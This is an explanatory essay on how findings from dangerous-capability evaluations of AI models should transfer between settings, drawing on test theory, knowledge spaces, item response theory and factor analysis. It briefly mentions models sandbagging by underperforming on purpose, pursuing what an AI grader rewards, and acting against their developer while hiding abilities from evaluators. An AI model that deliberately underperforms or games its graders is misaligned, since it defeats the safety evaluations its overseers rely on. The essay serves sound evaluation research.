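# How AI capability findings in one setting should transfer to ratings in others

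## What it means to transfer a capability finding

Before an AI developer releases a new model, evaluators test what it can do, including dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Evaluators can run only a limited number of tests, under conditions they choose, and users will later bring the model tasks and tools that no test included. The developer must still decide how capable the model is across all these uses and how strong its safeguards need to be. It does so by transferring results from the settings evaluators tested to settings nobody tested. It remains unsettled when that step is sound, and in which direction.

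The same model can score very differently on the same task when the setting changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to act to find out what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 81.2%.

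The two setups differ in what the model can remember. Each uses a harness, the software that passes the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, describes both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The standard one lets the model keep notes of its choosing as it plays. The adapted one preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work. For GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapted harness raised the score at maximum reasoning effort from 62.7% to 98.6%, and the run cost about a third less. Reasoning effort mattered far less than memory. With effort set to none, the same model scored 96.7% on the adapted harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had shown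 the same pattern in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Sol solved all six with OpenAI's own harness.

Both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are valid. The standard harness compares models from different providers on equal terms, while the adapted one comes closer to showing what this model can do when its memory works as its developer intended. Whoever rates the model has to know whether the rating is meant to compare it with other models or to estimate its own capability.

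### Findings, settings, ratings and thresholds

A finding is the result of a particular test in a particular setting. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The claim that the model is good at exploring unfamiliar environments is an inference from that finding. A rating is the capability level that a developer officially assigns to a model for a domain or a setting, and the model's safeguards depend on it.

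A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, also describes thresholds based on the computing power used in training, estimated risk and specific harmful outcomes. Capability thresholds are the most common because capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to the danger than computing power is. The brief still calls capability an indirect proxy for risk.

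Two settings can differ in domain, as biology differs from network security, or in difficulty, as a hardened corporate network is harder to attack than a home router. They can also differ in stakes, meaning the harm a failure would cause. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same ability to classify cases carries a different weight in criminal justice than in recommending entertainment. Finally, settings can differ in test conditions, which include how evaluators access the model, which tools it may use and how much computation it is allowed. The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra differ only in test conditions. Transfers that matter for safety usually change several of these things at once. For example, a written quiz on virology and a novice's attempt to grow a virus over several months both belong to biology but have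 little else in common.

Test conditions also raise the question of what has the capability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count only the trained network as the model and treat everything around it, including the procedure that picks the next word, as background conditions. They regard this as a convention and allow that very elaborate scaffolding may amount to a new model. The convention is useful for ratings because it makes Astra with the adapted harness and Astra with the standard one a single model under two conditions, so both findings bear on the same rating. If the harness counted as part of the model, a developer could rate the weaker combination and leave customers to build the stronger one.

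### Capability and propensity

According to Harding and Sharadin, a model has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not want the definition to depend on whether a language model is an agent with intentions. Because the definition concerns what would happen under the right circumstances, a model can have a capability that it has never displayed.

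Propensity, unlike capability, is how often a model does something when nothing forces it to. A model that could write a convincing fraudulent email but almost always declines has the capability and a low propensity. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems yet has great trouble working out what its user wanted. That could be an inability. But Mowshowitz also notes that the model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would score highly, which looks more like a tendency to aim at something else. On the conditional account, evaluators can find out which it is by getting the model to try. They do this through elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort to bring out a model's best performance.

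Ratings, thresholds and the question of transfer mostly concern capability. But every test measures behaviour, which depends on both capability and propensity. A model that refuses a task can score zero, just like a model that is unable to do it. Evaluators therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained without refusals.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

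A model that finds and exploits a security hole has shown that it can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound, since the model can do at least this much and perhaps more. A success is weak evidence, though, if the model saw the answers in training or made a lucky guess. One success in fifty attempts would also hardly count as "reliably" under Harding and Sharadin's definition, but it might be enough for an attacker who can make fifty attempts.

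A failure has more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have received a poor prompt, worked in a harness that discarded its reasoning, refused the task, or deliberately scored below its ability (sandbagging). Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of vulnerability. With new scaffolding from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. The 5% was therefore far below what the model could already do. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 two years later follows the same pattern.

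Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has reached the best a model can do. They soften this conclusion somewhat for misuse, where the relevant ceiling is what the people misusing the model could get out of it. Evaluators who are better at elicitation than the attackers, for instance because only the evaluators can fine-tune the model, could then learn something from a model's failure. They accept this in principle but judged that the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of it. They do not extend the exception to a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, since such a model might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to bring out.

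A model's failure on a task does not by itself set an upper bound on its capability. If there is also good evidence that elicitation was strong, the failure can sometimes support a rule-out, a conclusion that the model lacks the capability, at least for a specified kind of attacker.

A lower bound holds in the setting where evaluators established it. Barnett and Thiergart observe that if a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test, we can expect it to answer a similar share of further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man called Kevin, who claims he can spot forged Ming vases. If his examiners show him only Yuan vases, his success is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar. Likewise, a finding about a model transfers as far as the new setting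 resembles the old one in the respects that the capability depends on.

### The asymmetric rule

Judging similarity case by case is laborious, and a simpler rule is on offer that orders settings by risk instead. It has two parts:

1. If a model has shown a capability in a high-risk setting, assume that it has the capability in lower-risk settings.
2. If a model has shown a capability in a low-risk setting, do not assume that it has the capability in higher-risk settings.

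The rule thus allows downward transfer and forbids upward transfer. A developer who follows it has no rating for the higher-risk setting until someone tests the model there or finds other evidence. The rule does not imply that the model lacks the capability in that setting.

Both parts start from a success, but a finding can also be a failure, so there are four cases. In the table, the lower-risk setting is a poorly defended computer network and the higher-risk setting is a well-defended one.

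| Finding | Direction | Question | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against the well-defended network | Down | Can the model break into the poorly defended one? | Yes: assume that it can |
| Success against the poorly defended network | Up | Can the model break into the well-defended one? | Yes: do not assume that it can |
| Failure against the well-defended network | Down | Is the model also unable to break into the poorly defended one? | No |
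| Failure against the poorly defended network | Up | Is the model also unable to break into the well-defended one? | No |

Failure in a harder setting is weak evidence of failure in an easier one, because a model that cannot break into a well-defended network may still be able to break into a poorly defended one. Inferring failure in the harder setting from failure in the easier one requires knowing that the model is unable to do the easier task. If the first part of the rule holds without exceptions, every model that can break into the well-defended network can also break into the poorly defended one, so a model that is unable to break into the second is also unable to break into the first. But a failed test does not prove that the model is unable to do the task.

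Developers have a strong practical reason to make the inference anyway, because if a model does badly on cheap, easy tests, they can skip the expensive ones. Barnett and Thiergart examine a similar inference, in which developers watch for "precursor" capabilities and treat further scaling as safe while these are missing. They object that capabilities need not arrive in the expected order. A precursor and the dangerous capability it was expected to precede can appear together, for example when both depend on some third improvement.

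The rule leaves out two more kinds of transfer. One is sideways transfer, in which someone assumes that a capability a model has shown in one domain, such as cyberattacks, carries over to another of similar risk, such as biology. The other is transfer between settings that differ only in test conditions. The two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 both carry practically no risk, so ordering them by risk doesn't settle which score should count. Under the lower-bound principle, the higher score counts if the question is what the model can do.

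### Harder tasks and greater harm

The table may make the rule look more plausible than it is, because the well-defended network is both the harder target and, presumably, the one where a break-in would do more damage. "High-risk" can mean either difficult to attack or damaging if attacked, and a target often has one property without the other. The Frontier Model Forum describes risk in terms of the likelihood and magnitude of harm. Difficulty affects likelihood, since a model that cannot do a task will not cause harm by doing it, but difficulty has no fixed connection with magnitude.

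If high-risk means harder, downward transfer rests on the ordinary expectation that whoever can do the harder version of a task can do the easier one, though how far the probabilities support this is a separate question. The ban on upward transfer is also sensible, because success on easy tasks doesn't show that a system can do hard ones.

Now suppose that high-risk means more harmful. A fraudulent email to the operator of a power station could do far more harm than one to the owner of a flower shop, though writing them may take the same skill. A model that writes one well can very probably write the other, so banning upward transfer discards good evidence. Downward transfer also becomes unreliable, because a model might be able to recite the well-documented recipe for a dangerous substance but unable to design a harmless new one. Only the relative difficulty of the tasks supports the inference,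 and on this reading a riskier setting need not involve a harder task. A model may also behave differently in a test because the task looks dangerous, whatever its ability.

### A claim about models or a default for developers

The rule can be read as an empirical claim or as a precautionary default. As an empirical claim, it means that capabilities shown in high-risk settings are generally present in lower-risk ones, but that capabilities shown in lower-risk settings are not generally present in high-risk ones. Researchers can test this by taking models that have succeeded in one setting and counting how many also succeed in the other. As a precautionary default, the rule gives the rating a developer should enter while such evidence is missing. A default can be wrong fairly often and still be a good one, provided that its errors do little harm.

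The asymmetry looks odd in this second use. Wrongly assuming a capability in a lower-risk setting leads the developer to add some unnecessary safeguards, while wrongly declining to assume one in a higher-risk setting may leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Under the rule, developers therefore assume capabilities more readily where overlooking one would do little damage than where it would do a lot. Barnett and Thiergart's view of lower bounds supports the opposite approach, because it holds that safeguards must at least match the capabilities a model has demonstrated and should go beyond them, although nobody can be certain how far.

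A defender of the rule can fairly reply that if every success on an easy task counted as a success on the hard and dangerous ones, almost any competent model would cross every threshold, and the ratings would no longer separate the models that need strong safeguards from those that do not. The defender can add that "do not assume" is an instruction to test. Whether the second part of the rule is cautious or careless then depends on what the developer does with the model until those tests are done, which the rule does not specify.

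## When success in one setting implies success in another

The asymmetric rule, read as an empirical claim, predicts which combinations of success and failure evaluators will find when they give many models the same tasks. Education researchers have long studied such combinations in people. A school system with 10,000 students and an 80-problem test has much the same problem as an evaluator with a new model. Asking everything takes too long, so both benefit from knowing which answers they can infer from others. The resulting theories support downward transfer, but only where one task is harder than the other in a fairly precise sense.

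### Guttman scales

The simplest of these theories goes back to a 1944 paper by Louis Guttman. Koppen (1989), in *Ordinal Data Analysis*, describes a Guttman scale as a joint ordering of people and tasks, in which a person succeeds at a task exactly when the person stands above it. Put AI models in place of people, and four hacking tasks might form a scale like this one:

| Tasks passed | Explain a known software flaw | Exploit it on a practice machine | Break into a poorly defended network | Break into a well-defended network |
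|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Four tasks allow 16 combinations of success and failure, and only these five fit the scale. With ten tasks, 11 of 1,024 combinations would fit. On the scale, a model that succeeds at a hard task also succeeds at every easier one, so downward transfer never fails. Upward transfer can fail, because a model that breaks into the poorly defended network may not get into the better-defended one. A Guttman scale therefore gives exactly the asymmetric rule, with difficulty in place of risk.

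Evaluators can check whether their results form a Guttman scale. *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998) describes the usual layout, which sorts test-takers by score and tasks by how many test-takers passed them. If the results form a scale, the successes fill a triangle. Koppen writes that a single Guttman scale fully describes pass-or-fail data only in very exceptional cases.

Language models give further reason for doubt. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes them as solving challenging problems while often failing at seemingly simpler ones. A problem that looks simple to a person may be hard for a model, so results that don't fit a human ranking of tasks by difficulty could still fit a different ranking. A developer who wants to rely on downward transfer would then need to work out that ranking from models' results.

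### Surmise relations

Doignon and Falmagne founded knowledge space theory in 1985, partly because they doubted that competence is a quantity one can measure. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) describes a student by the exact set of problem types the student has mastered, called the student's knowledge state. Under this theory, mastery of particular problems can imply mastery of particular others, even if the problems don't all fall into a single order of difficulty.

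In knowledge space theory, the surmise relation is the set of these inferences. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026), which assesses study advice from language models, uses p ≤ q to mean that mastery of q implies mastery of p. The relation is transitive, so if q implies p and p implies o, then q implies o.

*Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* (Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues, 1990) illustrates how success on one problem can imply success on another, using five school problems: multiplying whole numbers, multiplying decimals, multiplying fractions, finding 30% of 34, and working out a girl's age from a chain of fractions. In the first sketch, a student who can solve the age problem can also do all three kinds of multiplication. A student who can multiply decimals can also multiply whole numbers, but not necessarily fractions. Solving the percentage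 problem does not imply being able to solve the age problem, or vice versa, but solving either implies being able to multiply decimals. The sketch allows 10 of the 32 possible knowledge states, compared with six under a Guttman scale.

Some pairs of tasks allow no valid transfer in either direction, even if most people would say that one is harder. The rule does not account for such pairs, because it permits downward transfer between any two settings once someone has ranked them by risk.

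Success on one task can be evidence of success on another without logically implying it. Falmagne and colleagues remark that a student who can name five of the nine judges on the US Supreme Court can most likely name the vice president too. The inference rests on how knowledge tends to be distributed among students. A surmise relation is thus a fact about a population, and one that holds for students need not hold for language models, which did not learn in the order of a school curriculum. Likewise, an ordering of hacking tasks based on how human hackers acquire their skills need not hold for models.

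A surmise relation also gives each task a single set of prerequisites, which Falmagne and colleagues call "certainly absurd in general". Someone who solves three equations in three unknowns may have used determinants, inverted a matrix, or eliminated unknowns by adding and subtracting the equations, and we cannot tell which from the solution. Falmagne and colleagues therefore moved to a looser structure, the knowledge space, in which a task can have several alternative sets of prerequisites. In their revised version of the five-problem example, a student who can multiply decimals must be able to multiply whole numbers, fractions, or both, but we cannot tell which.

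Success at a harder task may not imply success at an easier one if the harder task can be done in more than one way. For example, a model might get into a well-defended network by sending an employee a convincing message and obtaining a password. The same model may still fail at the easier task of getting into a neglected server, where the only way in is through a software flaw. To infer the easier ability from the harder one, evaluators need to know either how the model succeeded or that every way of doing the harder task requires the easier ability.

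### A worked example

Most implications between real tasks will have exceptions, so it helps to put probabilities on them. In an invented example, 20% of 1,000 models have a harder ability. Of the models with the harder ability, 95% also have an easier one, compared with 50% of the models without it.

| | Has the easier ability | Lacks the easier ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the harder ability | 190 | 10 | 200 |
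| Lacks the harder ability | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

A model with the harder ability has a 95% chance (190/200) of also having the easier one, while a model with the easier ability has only a 32% chance (190/590) of also having the harder one. With these numbers the rule works well, since downward transfer is nearly always right and upward transfer would usually be wrong.

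Both fractions have the same numerator, the 190 models with both abilities. They differ only because 590 models have the easier ability and 200 have the harder one. Learning that a model has either ability raises the probability that it has the other by the same factor, about 1.6. The probability of the easier ability rises from 59% to 95%, and that of the harder one rises from 20% to 32%. Success in the easier setting is therefore a reason to look for the harder ability, but not enough to assume it.

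The result also depends on how many models have the harder ability, which can change over time. Suppose that a few years later 80% of models have it and the other two percentages stay the same. A model that succeeds in the easier setting would then have an 88% chance of having the harder ability. "Do not assume" would no longer be good advice, as it was for the earlier models, even though the tasks have not changed.

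High probabilities also can weaken when chained, unlike exact implications. If a developer carries a finding down three steps of difficulty, and each step holds with 95% probability, the probability that the model has the easiest ability may be about 86%. This figure assumes that each step is as reliable for models with the harder abilities as it is for models in general. If it isn't, the probability can be much lower.

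To fill in such a table for real tasks, evaluators need to know which models passed which tasks, not just the overall pass rates. If 30% of models pass a hard test and 60% pass an easy one, every model that passed the hard test may also have passed the easy one, or none of them may have. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish results question by question, which would help provide this information.

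### What a failure in the easier setting shows

If downward transfer has no exceptions, any model that can do the harder task can also do the easier one. This is logically equivalent to saying that a model that cannot do the easier task cannot do the harder one.

Knowledge space theorists collect data in this form. Doignon and Falmagne describe asking experienced teachers to imagine a student who has failed a given set of problems and say whether it is practically certain that the student will fail another. Five problems give 75 such questions, although the answers to some settle many of the others. The teachers must assume that the student makes no careless errors or lucky guesses, so the questions concern the student's ability rather than their performance on a particular day.

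When downward transfer has exceptions, failure in the easier setting makes failure in the harder one probable but not certain. In the worked example, 410 models lack the easier ability, and 400 of them (97.6%) also lack the harder one. The other ten are among the 200 models that have the harder ability, so a developer who used the easier test to screen for that ability would miss 5% of those 200.

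The 97.6% figure also depends heavily on the harder ability being rare. In the later population, where 80% of models have that ability, downward transfer is still right 95% of the time, but inability in the easier setting implies inability in the harder one only 71% of the time. A developer who knows how reliable downward transfer is therefore needs a separate calculation to find how reliable its contrapositive is, and that calculation must include how common the harder ability is.

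These figures all concern ability, but evaluators see only test results. Suppose weak elicitation made 30% of the models with the easier ability fail the test for it. In the original population, a model that failed would then have an 88.6% probability of lacking the harder ability, compared with 80% with no test at all. Deliberate underperformance could make a failed test even less informative, since the models that hide the easier ability may be the ones that have the harder one.

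A precautionary default does not let us infer that a model without the easier ability also lacks the harder one. "If a model has shown the harder ability, rate it as having the easier one" is an instruction to whoever writes the rating. If the developer has followed it and the rating does not include the easier ability, we can conclude only that the developer has no record of the model showing the harder one. The model could still have both abilities.

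Such a default can be worth following even when the matching factual claim is false, because its errors may do little harm. Suppose that only 40% of the models with the harder ability in the worked example had the easier one, and nothing else changed. Assuming that a model with the harder ability also has the easier one would then be wrong more often than right, and failure in the easier setting would slightly raise the probability of the harder ability, from 20% to 23%, instead of lowering it.

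A developer who defends downward transfer merely as caution therefore can't use it to help show that a model is safe. Treating failure on easy tests as ruling out success on hard ones requires evidence that downward transfer actually holds. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the evidence behind a safety claim should be more stringent the more severe and irreversible the harm if the claim is false. On that view, a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability would have to meet a high standard of evidence, and the convenience of a default doesn't count as evidence.

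### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Guttman scales treat success as all or nothing. Item response theory keeps the idea of a single scale for test-takers and tasks but makes success a matter of chance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses it to compare AI models, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model, sets out the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

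p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 88% of the time if its ability is two units higher than the difficulty, and 12% of the time if it is two units lower. CAISI rescales these units so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of success. A model with a 50% chance at one task would have a 91% chance at a task 400 points easier and a 9% chance at one 400 points harder.

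Under this theory, every model has a better chance at an easier task than at a harder one, so the theory supports downward transfer. But it handles both directions the same way. Evaluators estimate a model's ability from its results in any setting, then use that estimate to predict its chance of success in every other setting on the scale, whether harder or easier. For a harder setting, they might calculate a 9% chance of success, where the asymmetric rule would leave the rating blank.

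CAISI already makes predictions of this kind. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive, used the formula to fill in the rest, and gave the model a score of 32%. For Kimi K3, another Chinese model, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 exploit-development tasks. They gave that estimate a wider confidence interval than those for other models. The wider interval allows for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that exploit development and other hacking draw on different abilities, because the formula assumes they draw on the same ones.

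CAISI's own results give some reason to worry about that assumption. On ExploitBench, the benchmark it later used for Kimi K3, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On CTF-Archive, Mythos Preview scored 65.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%. The gap on CTF-Archive is small enough to be chance. Still, if one cyber ability lay behind both benchmarks, Mythos Preview should have been clearly ahead on both. (How far abilities in different domains go together is a larger matter, which researchers study with factor analysis.)

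The simple formula also assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks, and the data rejected it on all eight. They use a formula with a second number for each task, its discrimination a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)),

where b is the difficulty. Within every benchmark the discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten.

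When discriminations are unequal, the ranking of settings by difficulty can depend on the model. Suppose task A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and task B has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A model of ability 0 passes A 50% of the time and B only 12% of the time. A model of ability 3 passes A 82% of the time and B 98% of the time. B is harder than A for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one, so an inference from success on the harder task to success on the easier one runs in opposite directions for the two models. The benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used reward safe behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, so they measure propensity at least as much as capability. The discriminations of hacking or biology tasks may vary less. CAISI chose the simpler formula because it was simple and predicted results well.

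These formulas may also be hard to fit well to AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and that the abilities of models may form clusters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the formula to each. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the 25 questions that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Extra statistical constraints raised that to 68%.

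### Theories of capability

Whether a success transfers thus depends on which theory is true of the tasks and the models. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should say which theory they rely on. In their view, a benchmark score does not measure a capability directly, and treating it as evidence of one presupposes a theory of what being capable means. Most AI evaluations implicitly use classical test theory, which takes the observed score to be a true score plus random error and so averages over the questions. The average discards which tasks the model passed, and that information is needed to judge transfer.

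Jo and Wilson also describe skill models, in which each task requires certain skills, though test-takers sometimes slip despite having them or guess right without them. In one version a task requires all of its skills, and in another any one of them is enough. Whether downward transfer works depends on which version applies. Suppose breaking into the well-defended network calls for deception and exploitation, and breaking into the neglected server calls for exploitation alone. If the network requires both skills, success there implies the skill needed for the server, apart from lucky guesses. If either skill is enough, the test-taker may have used only deception, so success there implies very little about the server.

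All these theories treat errors as random noise, but Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption. A model's score shifts with the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context, and these shifts do not cancel out when evaluators repeat the test under the same conditions. The gap of more than 35 points between GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses is one example. If evaluators test the harder setting with one harness and the easier setting with another, a difference in results may reflect the harness more than the difficulty.

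Jo and Wilson do not think any one theory is best. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators document and justify their modelling decisions. A developer who uses the asymmetric rule would have to state what makes one setting harder than another and give evidence that models which succeed in the harder setting also succeed in the easier one.

### From success rates to levels

A rating scheme has to turn results like these into a level. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, describes one way to do this. Evaluators sort their tests by level of difficulty, run each test several times, and calculate the success rate at each level. They then plot the rates against difficulty, which usually gives a curve that falls from near 100% towards zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the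 curve crosses a cut-off chosen in advance, for example 10%.

Suppose a model succeeds 98%, 90%, 55%, 12% and 1% of the time at difficulty levels one to five. If its rating is the highest level at which it succeeds at least 10% of the time, it is rated four. With a cut-off of 50%, it is rated three. A low cut-off suits rating dangerous abilities, where an occasional success may be enough to do harm, but it also means that this model is rated four even though it fails 88% of the time at level four.

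A single number like this includes downward transfer, because a rating of four suggests that the model can also do what levels one to three require. Evaluators using Irregular's method can check this against the curve of success rates by level. If the success rate rises from one level to the next, either the levels are in the wrong order for that model or something went wrong with the tests.

### Ordering settings by harm

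Irregular assesses difficulty separately from harm. The curve shows what the model can do, and a separate analysis, the threat model, shows which combinations of capabilities would let someone cause a particular harm. A threat can have several such combinations, and a model with any one of them poses the risk. Irregular gives the example of an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks on its own. A model that can only write deceptive emails is irrelevant to this threat, but even basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving through a network greatly changes the assessment.

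Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testing mathematically and assume that evaluators can order tests on a single scale by the severity of the danger they detect. A test aimed above the system's true level of danger always fails, and the system's rating is the highest level at which a test succeeds. This is close to a Guttman scale with danger in place of difficulty. They tentatively support this ordering by noting that evaluators and safety researchers expect more severe capabilities to be harder for AI systems to achieve.

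Even if the ordering is right, a rating based on it tends to be too low, because tests can miss dangerous capabilities. In one model, if tests detect danger at a constant rate of two per level, the chance that the rating is at least a full level below the true one is e^−2, or about 14%.

Severity and difficulty probably go together to some extent, because owners tend to defend valuable targets better and some of the worst harms require many difficult steps. But the asymmetric rule applies to particular pairs of settings, and a general tendency doesn't establish which setting in a pair is harder. For example, a hardened practice machine in a hacking contest is a harder target than a water plant whose outdated control system has a published flaw, even though only an attack on the plant could hurt people.

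Suppose the figures from the worked example apply, with the practice machine as the harder task and the plant as the easier one. A developer who ranks the two by harm will treat the plant as the high-risk setting. Under the rule, if a model succeeds against a replica of the plant, the developer assumes it can also break into the practice machine, though only 32% of such models can. If a model succeeds against the practice machine, the developer does not assume it can attack the plant, although 95% of such models can.

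## How closely abilities in different domains move together

CAISI's formula places every model and every task on a single scale. If one scale were enough for all domains, a developer could calculate a model's biology rating from its software tests, and this sideways transfer would be no riskier than predicting one hacking score from another. Benchmark results give this idea some support, because models that do well in one domain usually do well in others. But a rating concerns a single model, which may not follow that pattern.

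### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers apply it to AI models in four steps:

1. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 1.
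3. They calculate the correlation between every two columns. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no such relation.
4. They look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce these correlations.

With a single factor g, a model's rescaled score on benchmark j is

z_j = λ_j g + u_j,

where the loading λ_j is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and u_j is everything peculiar to that benchmark, including luck. The correlation between two benchmarks should then equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 predict a correlation of 0.72. If many of the real correlations are far from these products, one factor is not enough. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis. They run the same calculation on tables of random numbers and keep only the factors that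 account for more variance than random data nearly ever would.

The rescaling in step 2 removes all information about difficulty. Suppose ten models score between 85% and 95% on an easy hacking test and between 1% and 6% on a hard one, and scores on one test rise linearly with scores on the other. The correlation is 1, yet the best model fails 94% of the hard tasks. A high correlation lets evaluators predict where a model will stand among other models, but to predict whether it will succeed, they also need to know how well the other models did. A correlation is also the same in both directions, so evaluators cannot use it to justify allowing downward transfer while forbidding upward transfer.

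### One large factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, which means the factor accounted for at least about 58% of each benchmark's variance (the square of its loading).

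An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), cited in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), found similar results. Across 591 models and twelve tests, the average correlation between tests was 0.73. The general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), which is the usual measure of model size.

The correlations can be even higher when the tests share a format. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,272 models on 56 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from law to abstract algebra. The median correlation between subjects was 0.916, and the lowest was 0.489. However, about 98% of these models were variants that members of the public had made from a fairly small set of base models, so they are weaker evidence about how abilities go together than thousands of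 independently trained models would be.

Some of the correlation also arises because the samples mix small models with large ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Two tasks that involve recalling attributes from a list had a correlation of 0.93, while judging sentences about sports and untangling a chain of lies had a correlation of 0.11. The average correlation across pairs of tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted what model size alone would predict, and a few pairs became slightly negative. Abilities were still correlated among models of similar size, but less closely.

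### One ability or several

Kearns examined construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a benchmark called "mathematical reasoning" might mostly measure model size. In a standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common, and it was moderately related to size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores along an S-shaped curve. In this analysis, three factors replaced the large one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

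Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The large factor therefore seems to have shrunk mainly because of the curve, which allows for scores flattening out near the top and bottom of a test, and not because size was included. This means that evidence for one general ability depends partly on the choice of statistical model, which matters to any developer who relies on there being one.

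Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three across 29 models and 27 tasks, and that Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

Zhu's own study tested whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tool use, measure anything that a general score misses. The data covered twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

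In a structural test, Zhu found that the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The largest factor accounted for as much variance as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks, and the next one for less than a single benchmark, which is below what random data can produce. In a predictive test on the same data, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be chance. It appeared with the linear methods that predicted best and reversed with methods based on decision trees.

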